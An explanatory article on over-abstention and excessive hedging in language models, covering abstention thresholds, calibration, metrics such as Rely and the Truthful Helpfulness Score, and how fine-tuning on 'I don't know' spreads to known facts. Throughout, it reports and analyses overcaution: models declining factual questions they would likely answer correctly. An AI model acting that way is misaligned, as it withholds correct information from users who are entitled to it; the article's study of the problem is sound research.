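# Over-abstention and excessive hedging in language models

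## What over-abstention and excessive hedging are

Over-abstention is the tendency of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to say "I don't know" to factual questions that it was likely enough to answer correctly. Excessive hedging is the tendency to give the right answer but add so many qualifications that the reader cannot tell whether to rely on it. Both can result from attempts to train models out of the opposite and better-known fault, stating falsehoods with confidence.

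Take the question "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" The answer is 1869. A model might reply in any of these ways:

- "1869."
- "1859." (Digging began in that year.)
- "I don't know."
- "I'm not completely certain, and sources may differ, but it was possibly around 1869. Please check a reliable reference."

"I don't know" is an abstention, because the model declines to give an answer. "1859" is a hallucination, which here means a wrong answer given when the model could have abstained. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word more broadly, for plausible falsehoods in general, but their opening example also fits the narrower definition. They asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

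The long reply is a hedged answer. A hedge is wording that weakens a claim the model still makes, such as "possibly" or "I am not certain, but". A grader looking only for "1869" would mark the reply correct, but a reader might reasonably look the date up anyway. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a real case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 consistently chose the right option over repeated attempts at a question about how to bring on a sneeze, but its reply included "not completely confident" and "I think". A method that scores confidence from a reply's wording therefore gave the correct answer a low score.

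Researchers draw the line between abstaining and hedging in different places. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, and counts "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) classes replies that contain both an "I don't know" phrase and the correct answer as "loosely correct". It is clearer to keep the two behaviours apart, because a hedge still gives, in a weakened form, the information that an abstention withholds.

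Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 48 of them right, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 20%. Either figure alone can mislead. For example, a model that declines every question makes no mistakes but is useless. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports both.

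Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. If a model states 80% confidence in each of 50 answers, about 40 should be right. Hedges can be well or badly calibrated too. "Possibly" suits an answer with an even chance of being correct, but it misleads when the model gets that sort of question right 95 times in 100. Hedges carry some information about whether an answer is correct, since the models in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones.

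### Other reasons for not answering

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining by whether they lie in the question, the model's knowledge, or human values. Over-abstention concerns the model's knowledge.

A safety refusal rests on human values. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to answer accurately, but it declines because the answer might do harm. Research on safety and research on abstention both use the term "over-refusal", which can cause confusion. Yang and colleagues point out that people decide what counts as harmful, whereas the line between known and unknown depends on the particular model. A large model may reliably give the opening date of the Suez Canal while a small one does not. Nobody can therefore write a fixed list of questions that every model should answer with "I don't know", as one might try to do for dangerous requests.

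A model can abstain too much only on questions that have a verifiable answer. Other questions have no answer that any model could give. "In what year did the canal open?" is incomplete if nothing in the conversation identifies the canal, and no one can look up how many ships will pass through Suez in 2090. A model is right to decline such questions or ask what the user meant. *I-CALM* (2026) separates research on these unanswerable or underspecified questions from research on knowledge gaps, where the question has a verifiable answer that the model may or may not have.

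Graders do not always make this distinction. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count a reply as an abstention both when the model admits ignorance and when it points out a problem with the question. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses separate labels, "unanswerable" and "abstain", but applies "unanswerable" whenever the model claims that information is missing, even if the question has an answer. The choice matters because a single abstention rate over a mixed set of questions counts justified and unjustified abstentions together.

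### When answering pays

The phrase "likely enough" in the definition needs a number. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points (the error penalty). If the model's chance of being correct is p, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining scores 0 for certain, so answering pays when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, that is, when

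p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. Under ordinary accuracy grading, λ = 0, so the threshold is zero and a guess is always worth making. For three larger penalties, the table gives the threshold and the expected score from answering at four probabilities of success.

| Error penalty λ | Abstention threshold | p = 30% | p = 70% | p = 85% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
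| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.90 |
| 4.5 | about 82% | −2.85 | −0.65 | +0.18 | +0.73 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −2.00 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

If a model would get a question right 85% of the time, it should answer when λ is 1 or 4.5 and abstain when λ is 9.

The middle value corresponds to a measured result. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on the multiple-choice questions of ARC-Challenge, with a prompt to abstain when uncertain. The model got 81.7% right and 18.0% wrong, and almost never abstained. At λ = 4.5, it scores 81.7 − 81.0 = 0.7 points per hundred questions, about the same as the zero it would get by abstaining on every question. That score averages over reliable and unreliable answers, so if the model could tell them apart, it could abstain on the unreliable ones and score well above zero.

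The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that recognise printed characters, and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. A later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the optimum rule for rejecting an input, now known as Chow's rule. In the version used by *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), rejecting has a cost of c, an error has a cost of 1 and a correct answer has no cost, so the classifier should answer when p exceeds 1 − c. A cost of 0.2 gives a threshold of 80%, the same as λ = 4, because c equals 1/(1 + λ). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. Credit of 0.75 creates the same incentive as a penalty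 of 3.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to derive the expected loss when a model answers but should abstain, or abstains but should answer. The loss is (1 + λ) times the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold. At λ = 1, declining a question with a 55% chance of success loses 0.1 points on average, while declining one with a 95% chance loses 0.9. A model therefore loses little by being slightly too cautious about borderline questions, and the serious losses come from declining questions it would almost certainly have got right.

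All this assumes that p is known, but in practice it is an estimate. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is no longer appropriate when the confidence scores are estimates.

### Could have answered, should have answered

If a model has a 30% chance of being correct on each of 100 questions and answers them all, it will get about 30 right and 70 wrong, for a score of about −40 at λ = 1. If it abstains on them all, it scores 0. Abstaining gives up about 30 correct answers but is still the right policy, because the model can't tell in advance which 30 they would be. Answering would score better than abstaining only if λ were below about 0.43.

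So over-abstention has two definitions. Under the loose one, a model over-abstains whenever it declines a question it could have answered correctly. This is close to what Yang and colleagues call over-conservativeness, where a model, after training, declines questions that it should originally have been able to answer. How many abstentions meet the loose definition depends on how we test whether the model could have answered correctly. Gao and colleagues describe a common, generous test that samples several replies and counts the question as answerable if at least one is correct. With ten samples, a question with a 30% chance of success passes that test 97% of the time, so nearly all of the 100 sensible abstentions above would count as over-abstention.

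On the strict definition, a model over-abstains only when it declines a question on which its chance of being correct exceeds the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) defines the corresponding ideal, threshold compliance, as answering exactly when the model's own probability of being correct is above the threshold. A model can meet this standard and still lose points if it underestimates its chance of being correct. Suppose it gives itself a 40% chance on questions that it in fact gets right 80% of the time. Declining them at λ = 1 is consistent with its estimate, but it would score higher by answering. Detecting such cases requires comparing the threshold with the model's actual success rate, which takes some work to measure.

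Under the strict definition, over-abstention also depends on the stakes, which are rarely written down. Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive λ satisfies that ranking, so the ranking is compatible with a threshold of 1% or 99%. Their example is that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit.

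The strict definition is the better test of whether an abstention was a mistake. The loose one measures how much correct information a cautious model withholds, which people also care about. For someone who can check an answer in a few seconds, λ and the threshold are both close to zero, so the two definitions nearly coincide.

### Why training produces too much silence

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, mostly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. Developers can teach it to abstain by finding questions it gets wrong, replacing the answers with "I don't know", and training on the result (abstention fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a grader gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies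 more likely. A ternary reward has separate values for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, for example +1, 0 and −1, which is the scoring rule above with λ = 1.

Developers have good reason to want models to abstain more. Kalai and colleagues (2026) found that most popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

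As Kalai and colleagues (2025) observe, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. This behavior is also easy to learn, because the same sentence fits every question, whereas each correct answer requires a different fact. To use the sentence only when it is appropriate, a model needs an estimate of p for each question, and training that only makes the sentence more common does not provide one.

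Gao and colleagues observed a consequence of this in reinforcement learning, using a training method that compares several replies to the same question. Early in training, among the groups of replies that bear on abstention, the most common type contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always earned the higher reward in those groups. Under fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the models quickly began to abstain more, often until they declined every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports, however, that moderate rewards for abstaining cut errors considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

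Fine-tuned models can show the same lack of discrimination. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer with the help of retrieved documents, includes two models fine-tuned to abstain under the name Trust-Align. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger. Had they dropped mainly their weak answers, the remaining ones should have been noticeably more accurate than before. They were not: 52.2% against 50.3% for the smaller model's original version, and 57.4% against 60.5% for the larger's. (The benchmark differs from the tasks for which Trust-Align was designed, so the result may understate what the method can do.)

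How serious this is depends on the definition of over-abstention. The smaller model declined 395 answerable questions, of which its original version got 43.2% right, so about 171 correct answers were lost. The larger model declined 401, of which its original version got 52.4% right. If every other reply was an error, then at λ = 1 answering all the declined questions would have slightly lowered the smaller model's score and slightly raised the larger model's. These percentages are averages, and each batch probably included some questions that the original model would have answered correctly nearly every time.

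Moon shows that abstention can depend only loosely on the odds. The experiment tested 12 versions of small open models, with the threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

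## Measuring whether a withheld answer was known

When a model says "I don't know", nobody sees the answer it would have given. Whether the abstention was a mistake depends on that answer, so researchers have to find other ways to estimate what the model knew.

An appendix to *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains the difficulty by treating the choice between answering and declining as a classification task, measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of answered questions that the model knew, and recall is the share of known questions that it answered. If a correct answer counts as knowledge, a grader can calculate precision by marking the answers. Marking the answers isn't enough to calculate recall, which also depends on how many questions the model declined but could have answered correctly.

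The model in the earlier example answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 48 right, so its precision is 80%. Its recall is 100% if it knew none of the other 40 answers, and 48/88, or about 55%, if it knew all of them. The graded answers are the same in both cases.

Xu and colleagues also warn against comparing models on such measures. Each model knows the answers to a different share of the questions, so the classification task differs between models.

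### Estimating what the model knew

Studies of abstention training often use the model's earlier version to judge whether it knew an answer it withheld. Yang and colleagues ask the same questions before and after training, and treat a question as known if the earlier version answered it correctly. This works only if training changes the model's willingness to answer but not its knowledge.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, found that a model's knowledge also shifts during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 questions that it already answered correctly with near certainty, so the training should have added no new facts. They then retested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Before training, the model gave the correct option a probability below 50% on 5,175 questions.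 After training, that probability was higher on 3,571 of them, or 69%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, the corresponding share was 12%.

The 69% overstates how many questions became known, because even a rise from 2% to 3% counts. If the probabilities had only drifted at random, about half would have risen. The measure for TriviaQA was coarser (how many of ten sampled replies were correct), so it often missed small shifts. Still, any question that does change status causes an error in the comparison. It counts a sensible abstention as over-abstention when the model has forgotten the answer and now declines, and it misses over-abstention when the model has become able to answer but declines anyway.

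The earlier version may also have been too cautious. When both versions decline a question, the comparison gives no evidence about whether either could have answered it. The comparison measures the caution that training added, so it is less informative for a model that often abstained before that training.

Testers can avoid this problem by asking the declined questions again without the option to abstain, then marking the answers. Xu and colleagues did something close to this with Llama 2-Chat 7B, an open model from 2023, by removing its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With a cautious system prompt, the model declined about 45% of a set of arithmetic questions and got 24.1% right. Without one, it declined under 5% and got 36.1% right, which suggests that the prompt prevented about 12 correct answers per hundred questions.

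The accuracy without a system prompt, which Xu and colleagues call a ceiling, is one only for a model whose skills stay the same. After supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic, the same model got 52.4% right. Forcing an answer also requires changing the prompt, and the new wording may alter the answers.

Forcing a model to answer a batch of questions it declined gives a fair estimate of its average chance of success on them, apart from any effect of rewording the prompt. It reveals little about any single question, because one correct reply could come from a model with a 30% chance of success or from one that was certain to succeed.

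Lucky guesses are a particular problem in multiple choice. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat got 45.6% of MMLU questions right. Suppose it either knew the answer or picked at random from the four options. It then knew about 27.5% of the answers and guessed another 18% correctly. If a later version declined exactly the questions it did not know, the before-and-after comparison would report that it had withheld 40% of its known answers, although every abstention was justified. (Real models can often rule out some options, so the line between knowing and guessing is less sharp than this.)

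#### Asking several times

Repeated sampling estimates how likely a model is to answer each question correctly. The tester draws, say, ten replies to the same question and treats the answer as known if the share of correct replies reaches a cut-off. The cut-off can match the abstention threshold, so this is the most direct test of the strict definition of over-abstention.

Ten replies, however, are too few to classify some questions reliably. If a question counts as known when at least five of the ten replies are correct, a question with a 60% chance of a correct reply fails the test 17% of the time, and one with a 40% chance passes 37% of the time. Higher thresholds have the same problem. If at least nine replies must be correct, a question with an 80% chance passes 38% of the time.

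Sampling settings also affect whether a question counts as known. Zhu and colleagues sampled free-form replies at a temperature of 1, which allows less probable wordings, but evaluated the trained models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. If the correct answer to a question appears in 40% of sampled replies and six different wrong answers appear in 10% each, the question would usually fail a 50% cut-off, yet with greedy decoding the model would probably answer it correctly every time. It is sensible to sample under the settings that people will actually use.

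Gao and colleagues describe a generous test that lowers the cut-off to a single correct reply. Yang and colleagues use the same standard in one of their training methods, where the cut-off is 10% of ten replies. The result depends heavily on how many replies the tester draws. A question that the model has a 5% chance of answering correctly passes 40% of the time with ten replies and 92% with fifty. On a four-option question, a model guessing at random passes 94% of the time with ten replies. Gao and colleagues repeat the test throughout training, so the estimate stays up to date as the model changes.

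Xu and colleagues build their training data without relying on a single cut-off. If all the sampled replies to a question are correct, they rank answering above declining. If none is correct, they rank declining above a wrong answer. If only some are correct, they rank a correct answer above a wrong one and leave declining unranked. Where they have no answer key, they use agreement among the replies, and favour answering when the most common answer accounts for more than half of them. Agreement is easy to check, but a model can repeat a mistake across replies, and the method then counts that mistake as knowledge.

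#### Choosing questions in advance

Another approach is to choose questions for which it is clear in advance whether the model should know the answer. Yang and colleagues had a model write 1,000 simple questions with answers, reasoning that it would probably know those answers. They also asked who wrote 1,000 scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not be expected to know. These sets can reveal gross failures but leave out borderline questions, where most of the difficulty lies. With the same prompt inviting abstention, the over-conservativeness score was 1.5% on the self-written questions and 12.5% on TriviaQA.

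*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, by Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), introduces a test called Abstain-QA. It labels each multiple-choice question answerable or unanswerable according to whether a correct option is present, regardless of what the model knows. Declining an answerable question therefore counts as a false negative, even if the model did not know the answer.

The test also combines two replies into one option, "I Don't Know/None of the Above". A model should choose this option if it knows the answer and sees that it isn't listed, or if it knows nothing about the subject. A high score on the unanswerable half could therefore come from knowledge or from ignorance.

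### Scores from a before-and-after table

Yang and colleagues sort each question into one of nine cells by the type of reply the model gives before training and the type it gives after. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions.

| After training | Correct before | Wrong before | "I don't know" before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 480 | 30 | 10 | 520 |
| Wrong | 30 | 110 | 10 | 150 |
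| "I don't know" | 90 | 210 | 30 | 330 |
| Total before | 600 | 350 | 50 | 1,000 |

The over-conservativeness score is the share of previously correct questions that the model now declines:

90 / (480 + 30 + 90) = 15%.

The prudence score covers the questions that the model did not answer correctly either before or after training, and gives the share that it now declines:

(210 + 30) / (110 + 10 + 210 + 30) = 66.7%.

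The honesty score is the average of prudence and the complement of over-conservativeness:

½ × (66.7% + 85%) = 75.8%.

A model that never abstains gets an honesty score of 50%, because its prudence and over-conservativeness are both zero. If that model declined at random but was otherwise unchanged, both figures would rise by the same amount and the score would stay at 50%.

The 30 questions that went from correct to wrong have no separate score. Yang and colleagues treat these changes as forgetting rather than dishonesty, and track the damage through overall accuracy. The model declined another 30 questions both before and after training, and these refusals all count as prudent, although it may have known some of the answers. In this example, the trained model correctly answered 10 of the 50 questions it had originally declined, which suggests that the original model was somewhat too cautious.

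### Scores from totals

Other scores need only the shares of correct, wrong and declined questions. Write these as C, W and U, which add up to 1. Xu and colleagues define truthfulness as 1 − W and combine it with accuracy:

reliability = α(1 − W) + (1 − α)C.

Since 1 − W equals C + U, this simplifies to C + αU. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns α and a wrong answer earns nothing. When α is fixed, this is the scoring rule with partial credit for abstaining, and α is the abstention threshold.

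For their main score, Rely, Xu and colleagues set α equal to the share of questions that the model answers, 1 − U. The score becomes

Rely = (1 − U)(1 − W) + UC = C + U(1 − U).

Under Rely, the credit for each abstention shrinks as the model abstains more. The total credit is U(1 − U), where U is the share of questions the model declines, and it peaks when the model declines half of them. Beyond that point, replacing a wrong answer with an abstention lowers the score, even though no correct answer is lost. Gao and colleagues still used Rely in 2026.

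Zhu and colleagues built imaginary models to expose faults of this kind. The original model gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong. They intended M1 to M4 to be steadily better versions of it.

| | Original | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong | 50 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 0 |
| Honesty score | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 1 | 1 |
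| Rely | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.548 | 0.750 | 1 |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1 |

M2 gives as many correct answers as M1 and fewer wrong ones, yet M1 scores higher on both honesty and Rely. M2 scores lower on Rely because the metric peaks at 50% abstention and M2 abstains more often than that.

The honesty score depends on which questions a model responds to differently from the original model. M1 declines 10 of the 50 questions that the original got right, while M2 declines 15. M2 offsets the extra five by correctly answering five questions that the original got wrong, but the honesty score gives almost no credit for new correct answers. For the same reason, M3 and M4 both score 1, although M4 answers twice as many questions correctly.

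Whether the honesty score is wrong about M1 and M2 depends on what we want to know. A user has no reason to prefer M1, but M2 withholds more answers that the original model could give. Someone studying over-abstention would want to see that difference, and the totals alone don't show it.

To replace the earlier scores, Zhu and colleagues propose the Truthful Helpfulness Score. They plot each model as a point, with the share of correct answers on one axis and the share of wrong answers on the other, and draw a line from the origin through the original model. The score measures how far the new model lies to the better side of that line, on a scale where a model that answers everything correctly gets 1. With subscript 1 for the original model and 2 for the new one, their geometric definition reduces to

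THS = C₂ − W₂ × (C₁/W₁).

For the invented model with 1,000 questions, this gives 0.52 − 0.15 × (0.60/0.35), or about 0.26.

The formula has the same form as the scoring rule with an error penalty, C − λW, but here λ is the original model's ratio of correct to wrong answers, so the penalty changes with the model and the test. In Zhu and colleagues' data, λ is about 0.4 for Llama-2-7B-Chat on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, and about 4.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the ARC-Challenge science questions.

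If a strong model answers every question and gets 95% right, its implied penalty is 19 and its implied threshold is 95%. It can then raise its Truthful Helpfulness Score by declining questions it has a 90% chance of answering correctly, which is serious over-abstention for a user with λ = 1.

### Correct answers lost per error avoided

A simpler measure keeps the user's λ separate from the model's behaviour. When a model becomes more cautious, divide the fall in correct answers by the fall in wrong ones:

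r = (C₁ − C₂) / (W₁ − W₂).

In the invented example, correct answers fell from 600 to 520 and wrong answers from 350 to 150, so r = 80/200 = 0.4, or two correct answers lost for every five errors avoided.

The ratio shows directly whether the change was worth making. The score is C − λW, so greater caution changes it by

λ(W₁ − W₂) − (C₁ − C₂).

If errors fell, this is positive exactly when r is less than λ. The hypothetical change is worthwhile for anyone who thinks an error is worse than losing 0.4 correct answers.

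Now suppose the model abstains at random on a share q of the questions it used to answer. It loses qC₁ correct answers and avoids qW₁ errors, so

r = qC₁ / qW₁ = C₁/W₁.

Random abstention therefore gives a ratio equal to the original number of correct answers per wrong one. It also gives a Truthful Helpfulness Score of zero, because C₂ and W₂ shrink in the same proportion and the new point stays on Zhu and colleagues' line. More generally,

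THS = (W₁ − W₂) × (C₁/W₁ − r).

A positive score means the model was better than chance at picking which answers to drop. In the invented example, the random baseline is 600/350, or 1.71, so a ratio of 0.4 is far better than chance.

The table applies the ratio to published results. Xu and colleagues' figures compare Llama 2-Chat 7B with and without the cautious system prompt, on the arithmetic questions and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Gao and colleagues' figures compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after R-Tuning, a form of abstention fine-tuning.

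| Change | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | r | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious prompt, arithmetic (Xu and colleagues) | 36.1 → 24.1 | 59.4 → 31.0 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Cautious prompt, GSM8K (Xu and colleagues) | 24.6 → 10.4 | 73.8 → 35.7 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| R-Tuning, ARC-Challenge (Gao and colleagues) | 81.7 → 10.3 | 18.0 → 1.9 | 4.43 | 4.54 |

On GSM8K, the cautious prompt did slightly worse than random abstention. Precision fell from 25.0% to 22.6%, yet Rely rose from 26.2 to 35.2. The prompt still raised the score at λ = 1, from about −49 to −25 points per hundred questions, because the model was wrong so often that declining almost any question helped. Declining every question would have scored zero.

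R-Tuning was about as unselective on ARC-Challenge, but the original model was usually right on that benchmark. At λ = 1, the score fell from about 64 to 8. In another near-random case from Zhu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored −0.1 out of 100 on Natural Questions after standard abstention fine-tuning.

Comparing r with λ shows whether the added caution was worthwhile, and comparing r with the random baseline shows whether the model could distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

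The ratio also depends on the mix of questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues added a warning about the consequences of mistakes to the prompt for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, and tested it on the 900 Abstain-QA questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition. Their published rates imply that the model lost about 0.25 correct answers per error avoided, against a random baseline of 0.43. Half of those questions had no correct option, so the model could not lose a correct answer by declining them. On the 450 answerable questions, it lost about 24 correct answers and avoided about 18 errors, a ratio of roughly 1.35 against a random baseline of 1.09. These numbers are too small to show that the warning did worse than chance, but they don't suggest that it did better.

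Abstaining more can also raise the overall score even when some of the individual abstentions are mistakes. Suppose a model newly declines 100 questions, of which 20 had a 95% chance of success and 80 had a 10% chance. It loses about 27 correct answers and avoids about 73 errors, so r is 0.37 and the score rises at λ = 1. The model would have scored about 18 points more if it had kept answering the 20 easy questions. Identifying those questions requires estimating the chance of success for each one, for example by repeated sampling.

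When training makes a model more cautious, r also reflects changes in the model's knowledge. The model may now give wrong answers to some questions it used to answer correctly, and new correct answers may offset other losses. If accuracy rises while errors fall, r is negative and there is no net loss of correct answers.

### Recognising an abstention

All these scores depend on the grader being able to tell an abstention from an answer. The easiest method is to search the reply for set phrases. Yang and colleagues look for wording such as "I'm not able to" and "I'm not familiar with". Zhu and colleagues check each reply against a list of refusal keywords, and look for an answer only if none appears.

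Checking for abstention phrases before checking correctness misclassifies hedged answers. "I'm not sure, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1869" is correct, but if "I'm not sure" is on the list of abstention phrases, the grader records an abstention. This makes over-abstention look worse than it is, because the user received the answer.

In the invented table, suppose that 20 of the 90 newly declined known questions had replies of this kind. Over-conservativeness should be 70/600, or 11.7%, instead of 15%. The model gave 540 correct answers after training, so r should be 0.3 instead of 0.4. Yang and colleagues partly correct for this by including such replies in accuracy, but their nine-cell table still counts them as "I don't know", so the same reply can raise both accuracy and over-conservativeness.

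Phrase matching also makes the opposite mistake of missing a refusal. One of the refusals that Xu and colleagues used in training thanks the user for the question, mentions limited computational abilities and recommends a calculator, but does not contain the words "I don't know". A grader whose list lacks the right phrase would find no answer and record an error.

Searching a reply for the correct answer can credit a model that has not chosen between possible answers. Zhu and colleagues accept a free-form reply if it contains any of the listed correct answers, so "It was either 1859 or 1869" would pass if either date were listed.

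Another language model can judge the meaning of a reply instead of its wording. Xu and colleagues had Llama 2-Chat 7B extract the answer from each reply, or output "refuse" if there was none. Gao and colleagues used the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to compare replies with the correct answers. A judge can recognise a refusal phrased in an unfamiliar way, but it still needs a rule for hedged answers. Without one, two judges may classify "possibly 1869" differently, and a comparison between models may partly reflect the choice of judge.

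Sometimes the scoring method counts an answer as an abstention. In one set-up, Madhusudhan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and counted every answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. They chose 3 because it gave the best results across the models. When both prompts included the same warning about mistakes, GPT-3.5 Turbo's abstention rate on the Carnatic music questions was 6.1% without the ratings and 42.8% with them. Some of the extra abstentions may have been correct answers that a user would have seen.

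## How fine-tuning on "I don't know" spreads to known facts

Abstention fine-tuning is meant to make a model decline the questions it would get wrong and still answer the rest, but the trained model usually also declines some questions it used to get right. The loss ranges from less than one correct answer per hundred questions in one experiment to more than 70 in another, and researchers can only partly explain the difference.

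R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is a common version of the method. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question in a training set that comes with an answer key.
2. Mark the replies right or wrong.
3. Keep the answer for the questions the model got right, and replace it with "I don't know" for the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the combined set.

Suppose a model gives the right year for the opening of the Suez Canal (1869) and the wrong one for the Panama Canal (1914). Fine-tuning then trains it to answer "1869" to the first question and "I don't know" to the second. The replies differ because the model had learned only the first date, but the questions differ by one word, and nothing in their wording indicates which date it had learned.

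Training can teach the intended rule only if the model has some internal signal of which dates it knows. If that signal is weak, the model can still fit the examples better by becoming more likely to say "I don't know" to any question about when a canal opened, including the Kiel Canal (1895), whose date it may know.

### What the training costs

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng et al., 2024) provided some of the early evidence. Zhu and colleagues report its results as a drop in accuracy after fine-tuning on "I don't know", from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. The model lost more than a third of its correct answers on each. Accuracy alone can't show whether the loss was worthwhile, because it doesn't count the errors that the training prevented.

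Gao and colleagues published both figures in 2026. They used R-Tuning to train two small open models from 2024 on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions. They tested the models on Natural Questions and on three datasets not used in training: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions), and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The table compares r, the number of correct answers lost per error avoided, with its random baseline.

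| Model and test | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined after training (%) | r | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 38.7 → 24.8 | 55.3 → 18.4 | 56.8 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 71.6 → 55.4 | 27.1 → 8.7 | 35.9 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | 55.8 → 27.9 | 43.9 → 6.5 | 65.6 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.7 → 10.3 | 18.0 → 1.9 | 87.8 | 4.43 | 4.54 |
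| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 23.0 → 9.3 | 44.5 → 3.3 | 87.4 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 49.7 → 35.4 | 33.3 → 4.5 | 60.1 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | 43.2 → 22.7 | 35.0 → 2.1 | 75.2 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 88.0 → 52.6 | 11.1 → 2.4 | 45.0 | 4.07 | 7.93 |

On ARC-Challenge, Llama abstained almost at random, so the accuracy of its remaining answers rose only from 82% before training to 84% after. On Natural Questions, the ratio was about half the random baseline, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 41% to 57%. Llama had therefore learned, to some extent, to distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't when they resembled its training set, but almost none of this ability carried over to ARC-Challenge.

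Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on the ordinary answers, with the same learning rate and batch size. That version still got 77.6% right on ARC-Challenge. Fine-tuning itself therefore reduced correct answers by about 4 per hundred questions, and the "I don't know" labels reduced them by roughly another 67.

The collapse isn't an inevitable result of the recipe. Qwen declined 45.0% of the same questions, and its loss ratio was about half the random baseline. (The training was still a bad bargain for anyone who puts λ at 1, because it cut the score from about 77 points per hundred questions to 50.)

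A difference in format may explain part of Llama's result, because the model was trained on questions without answer options and then tested on multiple-choice questions. When Zhu and colleagues trained the slightly older Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell only slightly, from 80.6% to 79.4%, and errors fell from 19.5% to 16.2%. The two studies also used different models and training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

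A change of format can also limit the spread of abstention. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 13B (2023) on 8,000 TriviaQA questions without answer options. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, even their most cautious version declined only 9.5% of the questions that it had not otherwise answered correctly, and 4.2% of those the original model had got right. When they added 284 MMLU questions to the training set, these figures rose to 79.0% and 44.6%, and accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%.

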